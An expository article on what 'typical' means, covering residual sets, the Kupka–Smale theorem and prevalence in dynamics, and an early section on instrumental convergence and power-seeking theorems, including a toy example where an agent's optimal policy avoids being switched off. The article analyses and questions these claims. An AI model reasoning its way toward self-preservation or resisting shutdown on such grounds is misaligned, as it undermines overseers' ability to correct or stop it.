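# What "Typical" Means: Residual Sets, Prevalence and Claims about Most Reward Functions

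## Background: typical dynamical systems and typical goals

In mathematics, a property is typical of a class of objects if it holds for nearly all of them, under some agreed meaning of "nearly all". Mathematicians need the word because many useful statements have a few exceptions. The theory of dynamical systems, which studies change over time under a fixed rule, has many theorems about typical starting points and typical rules. Researchers in AI safety make similar-sounding claims about goals. They argue that for most goals an artificial agent might have, it helps to stay switched on and keep options open. The two fields mean different things by "typical" and "most", and neither meaning quite matches everyday usage.

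### Rules that move points

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, a set of times and a rule that gives the state at each later time from the state at the start, as Math Insight's *Dynamical system definition* has it. In the simplest case the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, time runs in whole steps, and the rule is a function f, or map, applied over and over. A point x goes to f(x), then to f(f(x)), and so on. That sequence is the trajectory of x. (Textbooks usually say "orbit", a word with a different meaning in the theorems about goals.)

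The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* use the map f(x) = x²(3 − 2x) as an example. The trajectory from 0.4 runs 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028, 0.002, and so on towards 0. The trajectory from 0.6 is its mirror image and rises towards 1. The map has three fixed points, 0, 1/2 and 1, which never move. More generally, a periodic point returns to itself after some number of steps. Under the map x → 1 − x, for instance, 0.2 goes to 0.8 and back, so it has period two.

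The slope of f at a fixed point affects how nearby points move. If the slope is strictly between −1 and 1, they move closer with each step; if it is above 1 or below −1, they move away. A fixed point is hyperbolic when the slope there is neither 1 nor −1. For a point of period n, the same test applies to the slope of f repeated n times. In higher dimensions, a fixed point is hyperbolic when no eigenvalue of the derivative matrix there has absolute value 1. The slopes of x²(3 − 2x) at 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, 3/2 and 0, so all three fixed points are hyperbolic.

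Hyperbolic periodic points survive small changes to the rule, but other periodic points may disappear. Under the map x → 1 − x, every point except 1/2 has period two. Applying the map twice gives the identity, which has slope 1, so none of these points is hyperbolic. If the line is tilted slightly about its midpoint, from slope −1 to slope −0.99, every trajectory converges to 1/2 and no points of period two remain.

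An attractor is, loosely, where trajectories end up. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, defined attractors using the size of the set of starting points they attract. A closed set is an attractor if the points whose trajectories approach it have positive measure (a generalisation of length), and if no smaller closed set attracts the same points, except for a set of measure zero. In the example, 0 and 1 are attractors because each attracts half the interval, but 1/2 is not, because it attracts only itself.

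### Large and small parts of an interval

The sentence "every trajectory goes to 0 or 1" therefore fails at exactly one starting point. To say that this point does not matter, we need a definition of a negligible set, and there is more than one even on the unit interval.

A subset of the interval is open if around each of its points there is a short interval that lies wholly inside the subset. It is dense if every interval, however short, contains one of its points. Lebesgue measure extends the idea of length to complicated sets. A set has measure zero if, for every positive number ε, a list of intervals with total length at most ε can cover it. A single point has measure zero. The set of all fractions does too, because we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on, and the total length never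 exceeds ε.

The fractions are also dense, so a set can have measure zero and still have points in every interval. If the covering intervals are open, their union is open and dense, and so topologically large, even though its total length is at most ε, which can be arbitrarily small. *Prevalence*, by Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, gives several natural examples from dynamics of this conflict between topological size and measure.

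Exceptions of measure zero can be plentiful in other ways too. Milnor describes a quadratic map, x → x² − c with c about 1.4012, for which almost every starting point in a suitable interval converges to one dust-like set. The exceptions lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, but there are only countably many of them (they could be listed, like the fractions), so they have measure zero. Even an uncountable set of exceptions can have measure zero. *Probability as typicality* notes that almost all real numbers are normal, meaning that their digits contain every pattern with the expected frequency, although uncountably many are not.

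All this concerns typical starting points under one fixed rule. A theorem about typical dynamical systems is about a very large space in which each rule is a point, and about how large a part of that space has some property, such as having only hyperbolic periodic points. Lebesgue measure has no direct counterpart in such a space, so mathematicians use substitutes. The main ones are residual sets, which are large in a topological sense, and prevalent sets, which are large in a sense closer to measure.

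### Decision processes and reward functions

The AI safety results use a simpler setting, the finite Markov decision process, which is a standard model of an agent acting step by step. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory on this model. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each state and action, a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state, which don't depend on earlier states or actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. With n states, R is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, so asking what typical reward functions are like is again asking about typical points.

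A policy is a choice of action for every state. To compare policies one adds up the reward each collects, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less, and the value of a policy from a given start is the expected total

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states visited in turn. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. When the transitions involve no chance, fixing a policy turns the whole process into a dynamical system on finitely many states, and a state where the agent stays for ever is a fixed point of it.

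In a small example, an agent at a starting state can go straight to Off, or it can go to a hall and from there to room A or room B. Once it reaches Off, A or B, it stays there for ever. The start and the hall carry no reward, Off has reward 3, A has 2 and B has 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going to Off is worth 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 27. Going to A takes one more step and is worth 2 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 16.2, so the optimal policy switches the agent off. If Off and A exchange rewards, Off is worth 18 and A is worth 24.3, so the optimal policy keeps the agent running.

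There are six ways to assign the numbers 3, 2 and 0 to Off, room A and room B. Off is the best choice in the two cases where it gets the 3. In the other four, one of the rooms gets the 3 and is the best choice.

### Instrumental convergence

The idea behind these models is older and less formal. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals lead to the same means. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that several instrumental values can be identified that, if attained, would raise the chances of the agent achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The paper discusses five: self-preservation,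 keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

Bostrom pairs this with an orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Together, the two ideas explain the interest in typical goals. If we can infer little about an agent's final goals from its intelligence, we have to base predictions on what a very broad range of goals have in common.

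Bostrom is less clear about how broadly the thesis applies. He introduces it by referring to "almost any" intelligent agent and "almost any" final goal, but the thesis itself refers only to "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals. A wide range of goals need not be a majority of them. Bostrom also warns that convergent reasons do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since a clever agent may find means that nobody has thought of.

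Bostrom's thesis also moves from what would help agents to what they will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would increase an agent's chance of reaching its goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The example does not refute the thesis, which concerns likelihood, but it shows that Bostrom needs an argument for the step from the first claim to the second, which the thesis makes with the word "implying".

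### Almost all, most, and what to expect

"Typical" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion arises when someone proves a claim in one sense and readers take it in another.

An almost-all claim means that the exceptions are negligible. Such claims are common in dynamical systems theory; one example is "Almost every starting point of x²(3 − 2x) ends up at 0 or 1." Their great advantage is that they depend little on how one weights the points. In the example, any distribution that has a density gives the exception, 1/2, probability zero. Milnor accordingly says that the choice of measure hardly matters if one only needs to tell zero from positive.

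Physicists often use a looser version. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) counts a property as typical if the exceptions have measure at most some tiny ε, and adds that a statement like "this set has measure 1/3" is meaningless when the measure serves only to express "most". It also says that absolutely continuous measures (roughly, those with a density) all agree on what is typical. They do agree that exceptions of measure zero are negligible, but they can disagree when ε is small and positive, since a density may put nearly all its weight on a stretch of length 0.01.

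A majority claim means only that one side outnumbers the other. In the two-room example, most ways of assigning the rewards favour staying on, but the exceptions are two out of six, which is not negligible. The power-seeking theorems, the family of results that Turner and colleagues began, make claims of this weaker kind. Very roughly, under certain conditions on the environment, if you take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as favour the alternative. Turner and colleagues liken this to a vote, and they note in a footnote that it gives every version equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

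Readers usually want a forecast of what to expect, such as whether the next system will resist being switched off. Knowing that exceptions are negligible, or that a majority of objects have some property, does not support a forecast without a further premise about where the objects come from. For almost-all claims, this premise can be mild. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) states it as a requirement that a typical set of states have probability one under every initial distribution of interest. Where that holds, one can forecast without knowing which of those distributions is the true one.

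A majority does not convert to a probability as easily. Four out of six becomes a probability of two thirds only if all six assignments are equally likely, and if an engineer deliberately gives Off the highest reward, the assignment is certain to be one of the other two. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the missing premise explicit by interpreting "most final goals" as a statement about an agent whose goals are randomly generated, to express ignorance of what they are. On that reading, "more likely than not" and "with probability 1" are separate grades of convergence, and Tarsney still cautions that the results may have limited use for prediction. Turner and colleagues similarly write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. They then acknowledge that we do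 have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A claim about typical systems or goals is true or false only once someone has specified what "typical" is relative to. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) puts the question as "typical with respect to what?" An almost-all claim requires a space and a notion of negligible set, and the open dense set of tiny length shows that two reasonable notions can give different answers. A majority claim requires a list of cases to count, a weight for each, and an environment in which to compare them. Small changes in these choices can change the result. If γ is 0.5 instead of 0.9 in the example with the two rooms, the discounting for the extra step through the hall is heavy enough that Off also wins when its reward is 2, and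 the same six assignments now favour switching off, four to two. (Turner and colleagues' main result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run, which a short delay does not affect.) A forecast requires all of this and also a probability distribution that describes how real goals come about. That distribution depends on facts about designers and training, which counting reward functions cannot establish.

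## Residual sets and the Kupka–Smale theorem

The oldest definition of a negligible set of rules uses only open and dense sets, so it applies wherever we can say which rules are close to each other. René Baire introduced it in 1899. Ivan Kupka and Stephen Smale used it in the early 1960s to prove the Kupka–Smale theorem, which is still the standard theorem about typical systems.

### Meagre and residual sets

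A subset of the unit interval is nowhere dense if every interval contains a shorter one with no points of the subset in it. Any finite set is nowhere dense. A set is meagre (the older term is "first category") if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The set of fractions is meagre because it is a countable union of single points, but it is not nowhere dense, because every interval contains fractions. In other spaces, balls replace intervals in these definitions, where the ball of radius r around a point is the set of all points at distance less than r from it.

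A residual set is the complement of a meagre set or, equivalently, a set that contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. The two definitions agree because a nowhere dense set stays nowhere dense when all its limit points are added, and the complement of the enlarged set is open and dense. Removing countably many nowhere dense sets therefore leaves a set that contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. A property is generic if it holds on a residual set.

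Countable intersections let us require countably many generic properties at once. Each property holds on the intersection of a countable list of open dense sets. Countably many such lists combine into one countable list, and every point in the intersection of all its sets has all the properties. This is useful because many natural conditions on a dynamical system consist of infinitely many simpler conditions. For example, "all periodic points are hyperbolic" combines one condition for period 1, another for period 2, and so on.

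With uncountably many generic properties, there may be no map that has them all. For each number a in the unit interval, the numbers different from a form an open dense set, yet no number in the interval differs from every a. Similarly, "not being the map f" is a generic property that f itself lacks, so no map has every generic property. In *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967), a survey, Smale refers to generic properties but declines to call a diffeomorphism generic, a term people usually use for a map with many generic properties.

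### Baire's category theorem

The definition of a residual set allows the set to be empty. Baire's theorem rules this out in any nonempty complete metric space by showing that every residual set there is dense. A metric space is a set with a distance, and it is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set.

To prove this, let U₁, U₂, U₃, … be open dense sets, and take any ball B. Since U₁ is open and dense, B contains a closed ball B₁ of radius less than 1 that lies in U₁. B₁ likewise contains a closed ball B₂ of radius less than 1/2 that lies in U₂, B₂ contains a closed ball B₃ of radius less than 1/4 that lies in U₃, and so on. The centres form a Cauchy sequence, which has a limit because the space is complete. The limit lies in every Bₙ, hence in every Uₙ and in B. Every ball therefore contains a point of the intersection.

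The argument fails without completeness. Suppose the space consists only of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. Removing any one of them leaves an open dense set. There are countably many of these sets, and their intersection is empty, so the empty set is residual in this space.

### What Kupka and Smale proved

The theorem concerns diffeomorphisms of a compact manifold M. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near each of its points; the surfaces of a sphere and a ring are compact examples. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map of M onto itself with a smooth inverse, so it can be iterated backward as well as forward. Two diffeomorphisms are close in the Cʳ topology if their values and their first r derivatives are close at every point of M. The space of diffeomorphisms with this topology is complete, as Bonatti and Crovisier (2003) point out for r = 1 in *Perturbation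 lemmas and C1-generic dynamics*, so Baire's theorem applies to it.

Some maps in this space are too irregular for any useful general description, so a theorem about typical maps has to exclude them. Smale notes that any nonempty closed subset of M, such as a curve or a Cantor set, is the fixed-point set of some diffeomorphism.

Periodic points must be hyperbolic, as defined earlier. Near a hyperbolic fixed point p, the map contracts some directions and expands the others. The stable manifold of p consists of all points whose trajectories converge to p, and the unstable manifold consists of those whose trajectories converge to p when we run the map backwards. Smale's simplest example is doubling, z → 2z, on the sphere formed by adding a point at infinity to the complex plane. Doubling moves points away from zero and towards infinity, so the unstable manifold of zero is everything except infinity,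 and the stable manifold of infinity is everything except zero. For a periodic point of period m, the same definitions apply to the map repeated m times.

At a saddle point on a surface, one direction contracts and one expands, so the stable and unstable manifolds are both curves. Two curves on a surface meet transversally if they cross at a nonzero angle. If they only touch, a small push can separate them or turn the contact into two crossings. In general, two manifolds are transverse if, at every point where they meet, the directions along them together span all the directions in M. Manifolds that never meet satisfy this condition automatically.

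The Kupka–Smale theorem is then as follows. Let M be a compact manifold and let r be at least 1. The diffeomorphisms with both of the following properties form a residual set in the Cʳ topology:

- every periodic point is hyperbolic;
- for every pair of periodic points p and q, the stable manifold of p and the unstable manifold of q are transversal wherever they meet.

A Kupka–Smale map has only finitely many periodic points of each period. If it had infinitely many of some period, they would accumulate at a point of the compact space M, and that point would be a periodic point that is not isolated. This is impossible because all periodic points of a Kupka–Smale map are hyperbolic, and hyperbolic points are isolated.

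### How the proof works

Bonatti and Crovisier describe the usual method for proving results of this type as showing that a condition is open, which is the easy part, and then showing that it is dense by perturbing an arbitrary map until it satisfies the condition. Smale (1963), in *Stable manifolds for differential equations and diffeomorphisms*, applied this method one period at a time. Let Hₙ be the set of maps whose periodic points of period at most n are all hyperbolic.

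To see that Hₙ is open, suppose that a map f in Hₙ is the limit of maps f₁, f₂, f₃, … outside it. Each fᵢ has a periodic point xᵢ of period at most n where some eigenvalue has absolute value 1. Since M is compact and only n periods are possible, we can pick a subsequence in which the period is constant and the points xᵢ converge to some x. Then x is a periodic point of f. The derivatives converge too, so f has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 at x, which contradicts the assumption that f is in Hₙ.

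Density is harder to prove. The argument starts with fixed points in one dimension. A fixed point is a place where the graph of f meets the diagonal y = x, and slope 1 means that the graph is tangent to the diagonal there. Near 0, for instance, the map f(x) = x + x² has a single fixed point, with slope 1. Lowering the graph by 0.01 gives two fixed points, at 0.1 and −0.1, with slopes 1.2 and 0.8. Raising it by 0.01 leaves no fixed points. Both shifts therefore remove the fixed point with slope 1.

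Almost any small shift does the same for a general smooth map. By Sard's theorem, the values a smooth map takes at points where its derivative is singular form a set of measure zero. The lecture notes *Bifurcation Theory (the minimum)* prove an elementary version. Applied to g(x) = f(x) − x, the theorem implies that if c is not one of these exceptional values, the shifted map f − c has derivative different from 1 at each of its fixed points. On a manifold, one makes the shifts patch by patch, using a smooth cut-off function that leaves the map unchanged outside the patch. In higher dimensions, this removes only eigenvalues equal to 1. A further small change moves any other eigenvalues on the unit circle off it, since matrices without eigenvalues of absolute value 1 are open and dense among the invertible ones.

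Longer periods are harder to handle because a change to f at one point can affect f repeated n times at many points. Smale dealt with this by induction. Suppose all periodic points of period below n are already hyperbolic. There are then finitely many of them, and each has a small neighbourhood that contains no other periodic points of period up to n. For any point outside these neighbourhoods, the first n − 1 images are all at least some fixed distance δ from the point itself. A change confined to a patch much smaller than δ therefore acts only once along a trajectory of length n that starts in the patch, and the argument for fixed points works almost unchanged.

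Each Hₙ is therefore open and dense, so their intersection, the set of maps whose periodic points are all hyperbolic, is residual.

The other half of the theorem is harder because stable and unstable manifolds can be infinitely long. On a torus, each may be a curve that winds densely around the surface. Two such curves could cross transversally a million times and then touch tangentially, and an arbitrarily small change to the map could create a tangency far along them. The proof therefore handles compact pieces of the manifolds one at a time.

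Peixoto (1967), in *On an Approximation Theorem of Kupka and Smale*, carried this out for vector fields, which describe motion in continuous time, and noted that the result for diffeomorphisms follows. For a map, choose a small disc around each of the finitely many periodic points of period up to n in its stable manifold, and another in its unstable manifold. Run the map backwards k times on the stable discs and forwards k times on the unstable ones. The discs grow into larger compact pieces, which fill out the whole manifolds as k increases. For a given pair of points and a given k, transversality of the two pieces is an open condition, because a small change to the map moves compact pieces only slightly.

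The condition is also dense. If the pieces are not transversal, Peixoto alters the motion inside a thin tube that trajectories enter after leaving the small unstable disc, so that they emerge slightly displaced. A lemma of René Thom shows that an arbitrarily small displacement can make the pieces transversal. The discs do not move. There are finitely many pairs of points for each n, and countably many values of n and k, so the theorem's conditions define a countable intersection of open dense sets.

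Infinitely many conditions are necessary because Kupka–Smale maps need not form an open set. Kaloshin (1999), in *Generic Diffeomorphisms with Superexponential Growth of Number of Periodic Orbits*, studied open regions of the space of maps, called Newhouse domains, for r at least 2. In these regions, the maps with a curve of periodic points are dense. Periodic points on a curve are not isolated, so they are not hyperbolic. Any Kupka–Smale map in such a region therefore has maps arbitrarily close to it that are not Kupka–Smale. By the theorem, any map that is not Kupka–Smale also has Kupka–Smale maps arbitrarily close to it, so one could not determine which kind a map in such a region is from measurements of finite precision.

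### What follows from the theorem

By Baire's theorem, Kupka–Smale maps are dense, so every diffeomorphism has Kupka–Smale maps arbitrarily close to it. Mathematicians often use this as a preparatory step. For instance, Bonatti and Crovisier have a lemma that turns a chain of trajectory segments with arbitrarily small jumps between them into a true trajectory of a nearby map. The lemma requires all periodic orbits of the original map to be hyperbolic, which a small preliminary perturbation ensures.

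Yomdin's *A quantitative version of the Kupka-Smale theorem* quantifies the perturbation for maps with at least three derivatives. For every ε, there is a map within ε of the original whose eigenvalues at each point of period n have absolute values that differ from 1 by at least a positive amount, which depends on ε and shrinks as n grows.

Residual sets are also better than dense ones for combining results. Kaloshin showed that maps whose periodic points are all hyperbolic, and grow in number at most exponentially with the period, are dense in the whole space. He also showed that a Newhouse domain contains a residual set of maps that, for infinitely many n, have more than nⁿ isolated points that return after n steps. Both kinds of map are dense in the domain, but no map is of both kinds, so two properties can each be dense without any map having both. The fast-growing maps and the Kupka–Smale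 maps are both residual in the domain, so the maps that are both also form a residual set there. For each n, such a map has finitely many points that return after n steps, but for infinitely many n it has more than nⁿ of them.

What the theorem does not provide is a probability. This is easy to miss, since authors sometimes describe generic properties in language borrowed from measure theory. Palis and de Melo (1982), in *The Kupka-Smale Theorem*, explain a generic property as one that "almost all vector fields" satisfy. Katok and Hasselblatt (2012), in *Transversality and Genericity*, are more guarded and call hyperbolic behaviour typical "in a certain rather weak sense". Kaloshin states outright that the theorem does not imply that almost every diffeomorphism is Kupka–Smale, because even in finite dimensions a residual set can have measure zero. (The stronger conclusion happens to be true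 in the sense of prevalence, but it requires a separate proof.)

### A residual set of length zero

We can build such a set on the unit interval from the small open dense sets mentioned earlier, in which an open interval of length ε/2ⁿ surrounds the nth fraction. We list the fractions as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, and so on, and ignore any part of an interval outside [0, 1].

With ε = 1/2, the intervals have lengths 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, and so on. The third interval, centered at 1/2, runs from 15/32 to 17/32. The union of the intervals, U₁, is open and dense and has total length at most 1/2. The points outside U₁ form a nowhere dense set with total length at least 1/2.

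Repeating the construction with ε = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on gives open dense sets U₂, U₃, U₄, … of length at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. Their intersection G is residual because it is a countable intersection of open dense sets. But G lies inside every Uₖ, so its length is at most 1/2ᵏ for every k and is therefore zero. The complement of G is meagre and has length 1. A number drawn uniformly from the interval belongs to G with probability 0, although belonging to G is a generic property.

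G contains all the fractions, and Baire's theorem implies that it contains other numbers too. If G were just the set of fractions, it would be meagre. Its complement is also meagre, so the whole interval would be meagre and the empty set would be residual. Baire's theorem rules this out in a complete space.

### Dependence on the topology and on the space

A homeomorphism, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse, takes open dense sets to open dense sets, and hence residual sets to residual sets. Residuality therefore doesn't depend on how we choose coordinates, or on the exact formula for distance, as long as the same sequences of maps converge. This is an advantage over measure zero, which homeomorphisms don't always preserve. For example, the Cantor set, which remains after one deletes the middle third of the unit interval, then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces,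 and so on forever, has length zero. But there is a homeomorphism of the unit interval that shrinks every deleted gap to half its length. The gaps then take up only half the interval, so the image of the Cantor set has length 1/2.

It does depend on which sequences converge, and so on the topology. Suppose two maps count as close whenever their values are close, regardless of their derivatives. The map x → x/2 has a hyperbolic fixed point at 0. We can replace the map with the identity between −0.01 and 0.01 and join the pieces smoothly without moving any value by much more than 0.005. The new map has an interval of fixed points. Having only hyperbolic fixed points is therefore no longer an open condition in this coarser topology, and the first step of the proof fails. Peixoto met a related problem for vector fields on spaces that extend to infinity. A field there can have infinitely many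 hyperbolic rest points that become weaker further out. In two natural topologies, an arbitrarily close field may lack some of them. He therefore used a finer topology, due to Hassler Whitney, in which closeness can become stricter towards infinity.

For compact M, the Kupka–Smale theorem holds in every Cʳ topology with r at least 1, but few generic results hold so widely. Charles Pugh proved for r = 1 that the periodic points of a generic diffeomorphism are dense among its nonwandering points, which are those whose every neighbourhood meets itself again under some later iterate. In 1967 Smale listed the corresponding statement for larger r as unproved, and in 2003 Bonatti and Crovisier still had a proof only for r = 1. Real analytic maps, which are given locally by convergent power series, need a different argument even for the Kupka–Smale theorem, because one cannot change such a map in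 one region without changing it elsewhere. *From a differentiable to a real analytic perturbation theory* handles this by first making smooth perturbations and then using the heat equation to smooth them into analytic ones.

The Kupka–Smale property can stop being generic when only some maps are allowed. For example, rotating a sphere by a quarter turn about its axis fixes the north pole, where the eigenvalues are i and −i. Both have absolute value 1, so the pole is not hyperbolic. If all diffeomorphisms are allowed, a slight contraction near the pole can change the eigenvalues to 0.99i and −0.99i, which makes the pole hyperbolic. But if only area-preserving maps are allowed, as in many models of frictionless motion, the two eigenvalues must multiply to 1. After any small change to the map they are still complex conjugates, so both still have absolute value 1. Every area-preserving map close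 enough to the rotation therefore has a fixed point that is not hyperbolic, so the Kupka–Smale property is not generic among area-preserving maps. This is consistent with the Kupka–Smale theorem because the area-preserving maps are a meagre subset of the space of all diffeomorphisms.

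## Prevalence: a measure-like notion for spaces of functions

We can measure length on the interval, which is how we know that a residual subset of it can be tiny. A space of maps has no reasonable counterpart of length, so we cannot make the same check there. Prevalence, which Hunt and colleagues introduced in 1992, avoids this problem by defining negligible sets without first defining a measure of size.

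### Why there is no Lebesgue measure on a space of functions

A Banach space is a complete vector space in which every vector has a length, or norm. The continuous functions on the unit interval form a Banach space if the norm of f is the largest value of |f|. Another example is ℓ², the space of infinite sequences whose squared terms have a finite sum, with the square root of that sum as the norm. Both spaces are separable, meaning they have a countable dense subset.

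In n dimensions, Lebesgue measure is translation-invariant (moving a set doesn't change its volume) and gives every ball a positive, finite volume. No measure on an infinite-dimensional separable Banach space has both properties. To prove this, suppose that some ball of radius ε has finite measure. Because the space has infinitely many dimensions, the ball contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius ε/4. In ℓ², for example, if the large ball is centred at the origin, we can centre the small balls at the points that have one coordinate equal to 3ε/4 and all others equal to 0. Any two centres are about 1.06ε apart, which is more than the ε/2 needed to keep the small balls disjoint, and every small ball lies inside the large one.

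The small balls are translates of one another, so they all have the same measure. If the large ball has finite measure, each small ball must have measure zero, because infinitely many equal positive numbers have an infinite sum. Countably many balls of radius ε/4 cover the whole space, because it is separable, so the whole space then has measure zero. A nonzero translation-invariant measure must therefore give every nonempty open set infinite measure. The argument fails in n dimensions because a ball has only 4ⁿ times the volume of a ball a quarter its radius, so it can contain at most 4ⁿ disjoint small balls, or 64 in three dimensions.

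A weaker requirement is that translates of a set of measure zero also have measure zero. In n dimensions, the bell-shaped Gaussian distributions have this property. In infinite dimensions, as Hunt and colleagues note, a measure with this property assigns zero to every set if countably many sets of finite measure cover the space. Wiener measure, the distribution of the random paths of Brownian motion, lacks the property. In its standard form all the paths start at 0, so the functions with f(0) = 1 form a set of measure zero. Subtracting 1 from every function in this set gives the functions with f(0) = 0, which form a set of measure 1.

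The problem arises in dynamics and also in economics, where the space of possible preferences is infinite-dimensional. Anderson and Zame (2001) describe the economic case in *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*.

### Shy and prevalent sets

Hunt and his co-authors looked for a description of measure zero that would still make sense in infinite dimensions. A Borel set S in n-dimensional space has Lebesgue measure zero exactly when some probability measure μ, concentrated on a compact set, gives every translate of S measure zero. Borel sets are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions, and a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.

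If S has Lebesgue measure zero, we can take μ to be the uniform distribution on the unit ball. Nicolay's *Prevalence Theory* gives a short proof of the converse. The integral of μ(S − y) over all vectors y is 0, because every translate of S has μ-measure zero. If we exchange the order of integration, the same integral becomes the average volume of S − x, where x is drawn from μ. Every S − x has the same volume as S, so the average is the volume of S, which must therefore be 0.

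The condition on μ involves only translates and a probability measure, and both are available in infinite dimensions. So let V be a vector space with a complete metric in which addition and multiplication by numbers are continuous. A measure μ on V is transverse to a Borel set S if

- some compact set has positive, finite μ-measure, and
- μ(S + v) = 0 for every vector v in V.

A set is shy if it lies inside a Borel set that has a transverse measure, and prevalent if its complement is shy. Almost every element of V has a property if the elements with that property form a prevalent set.

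In the plane, for instance, a vertical line is shy. The uniform distribution on a horizontal segment is transverse to it, because each translate of the line meets the segment in at most one point, but the uniform distribution on a vertical segment is not, because some translate of the line contains the whole segment. We may choose μ to suit the set, but the same μ must work for all translates. If we could choose a new measure for each translate, every set except the whole space would be shy, since we could put all the mass on a single point outside the translate.

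Kaloshin and Hunt, in *A stretched exponential bound on the rate of growth of the number*, explain the definition in terms of random perturbations. If μ is transverse to the set of exceptions and w is drawn at random from μ, then for every function f, the perturbed function f + w has the desired property with probability 1. This probability is over the choice of w, with f held fixed. A property is therefore prevalent if a single distribution of perturbations produces it with probability 1 from every starting function.

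Jens Christensen had published essentially the same idea in 1972 under the name "Haar null sets", as Hunt and colleagues acknowledged in an addendum. Christensen worked with commutative groups that have a complete, separable metric, and used the sets to prove that certain functions on Banach spaces are differentiable almost everywhere. The addendum calls the two definitions equivalent for separable spaces. According to Elekes and Nagy, in *Haar null and Haar meager sets*, the definitions differ slightly because Christensen allowed the enclosing set to come from a class slightly wider than the Borel sets. The same Borel sets are still negligible under both definitions.

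### How shy sets resemble sets of measure zero

It follows directly from the definition that every subset and every translate of a shy set is shy. In n dimensions, the shy sets are exactly the sets of Lebesgue measure zero, so for reward functions on finitely many states, prevalence is the same as holding Lebesgue almost everywhere. Shy sets share two other properties with sets of measure zero, concerning countable unions and density, but these take a little more work to prove.

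Let μ and ν be probability measures on compact sets, with μ transverse to S and ν transverse to T. Draw x from μ and y from ν independently, and use x + y as the random perturbation. For any fixed y, the sum lands in a given translate of S with probability 0, because μ is transverse to S. Likewise, for any fixed x, it lands in a given translate of T with probability 0. The distribution of x + y is therefore transverse to both sets, and so to their union.

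A countable union of shy sets is also shy. The proof adds an infinite sequence of random vectors, one for each set. To make the sum converge, Hunt and his co-authors restrict the nth measure to a compact set of diameter at most 1/2ⁿ and move that set so that it contains the origin. The sum then has a limit because the space is complete, a property that Baire's theorem also uses. It follows that countably many prevalent properties hold together on a prevalent set.

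Prevalent sets are also dense. Given a ball and any candidate transverse measure μ, some compact set of positive μ-measure is small enough to fit inside a translate of the ball. That translate then has positive μ-measure, so the ball is not shy. Every ball must therefore contain points of every prevalent set.

In infinite dimensions every compact set K is shy, whereas in n dimensions a closed ball is compact and has positive volume. The multiples of differences x − y between points of K form a meagre set, so by Baire's theorem some vector v is not among them. Every line parallel to v then meets K in at most one point, so the uniform distribution on a segment in the direction of v is transverse to K.

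### Probes

The last proof used a measure on a line. Many proofs of prevalence similarly use Lebesgue measure on a finite-dimensional subspace P, such as a line or a plane. Such a subspace is a probe for a property if, for every f in V, the function f + p has the property for almost every p in P. (Strictly, the functions without the property must also lie in a Borel set B such that, for every f in V, f + p is outside B for almost every p in P.) A property that has a probe is prevalent.

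Here is a proof that almost every integrable function on [0, 1] has a nonzero integral. The space is L¹, in which the distance between f and g is the integral of |f − g|. Let S be the set of functions whose integral is 0.

The integrals of f and g differ by at most the distance between f and g, so the integral is continuous on L¹. The set S is therefore closed, and hence Borel. The constant functions serve as a probe. Let μ be the distribution of the constant function with value c, where c is drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The constant functions with values in [0, 1] form a compact set of μ-measure 1, as the first condition requires.

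For the second condition, let g be any function in L¹. The constant function c belongs to the translate S + g exactly when c − g has integral 0, that is, when c equals the integral of g. At most one c in [0, 1] satisfies this, and a single number has probability 0 under the uniform distribution. So μ(S + g) = 0 for every g, which means that S is shy and its complement is prevalent.

The same proof works with any other number in place of 0. Since there are only countably many rational numbers, almost every integrable function has an irrational integral. Constant functions are smooth, so they also serve as a probe in the spaces Cᵏ of functions with k continuous derivatives.

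The functions with integral 0 form a subspace of L¹, and the argument extends to any Borel subspace Y that is not the whole space. Nicolay shows that any vector a outside Y spans a probe. Each line parallel to a meets Y in at most one point, because the difference between two such points would be a nonzero multiple of a, and a would then belong to Y. For example, the sequences in ℓ² with convergent sums form a proper subspace, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … belongs to ℓ² but its sum diverges. The sum of almost every sequence in ℓ² therefore diverges.

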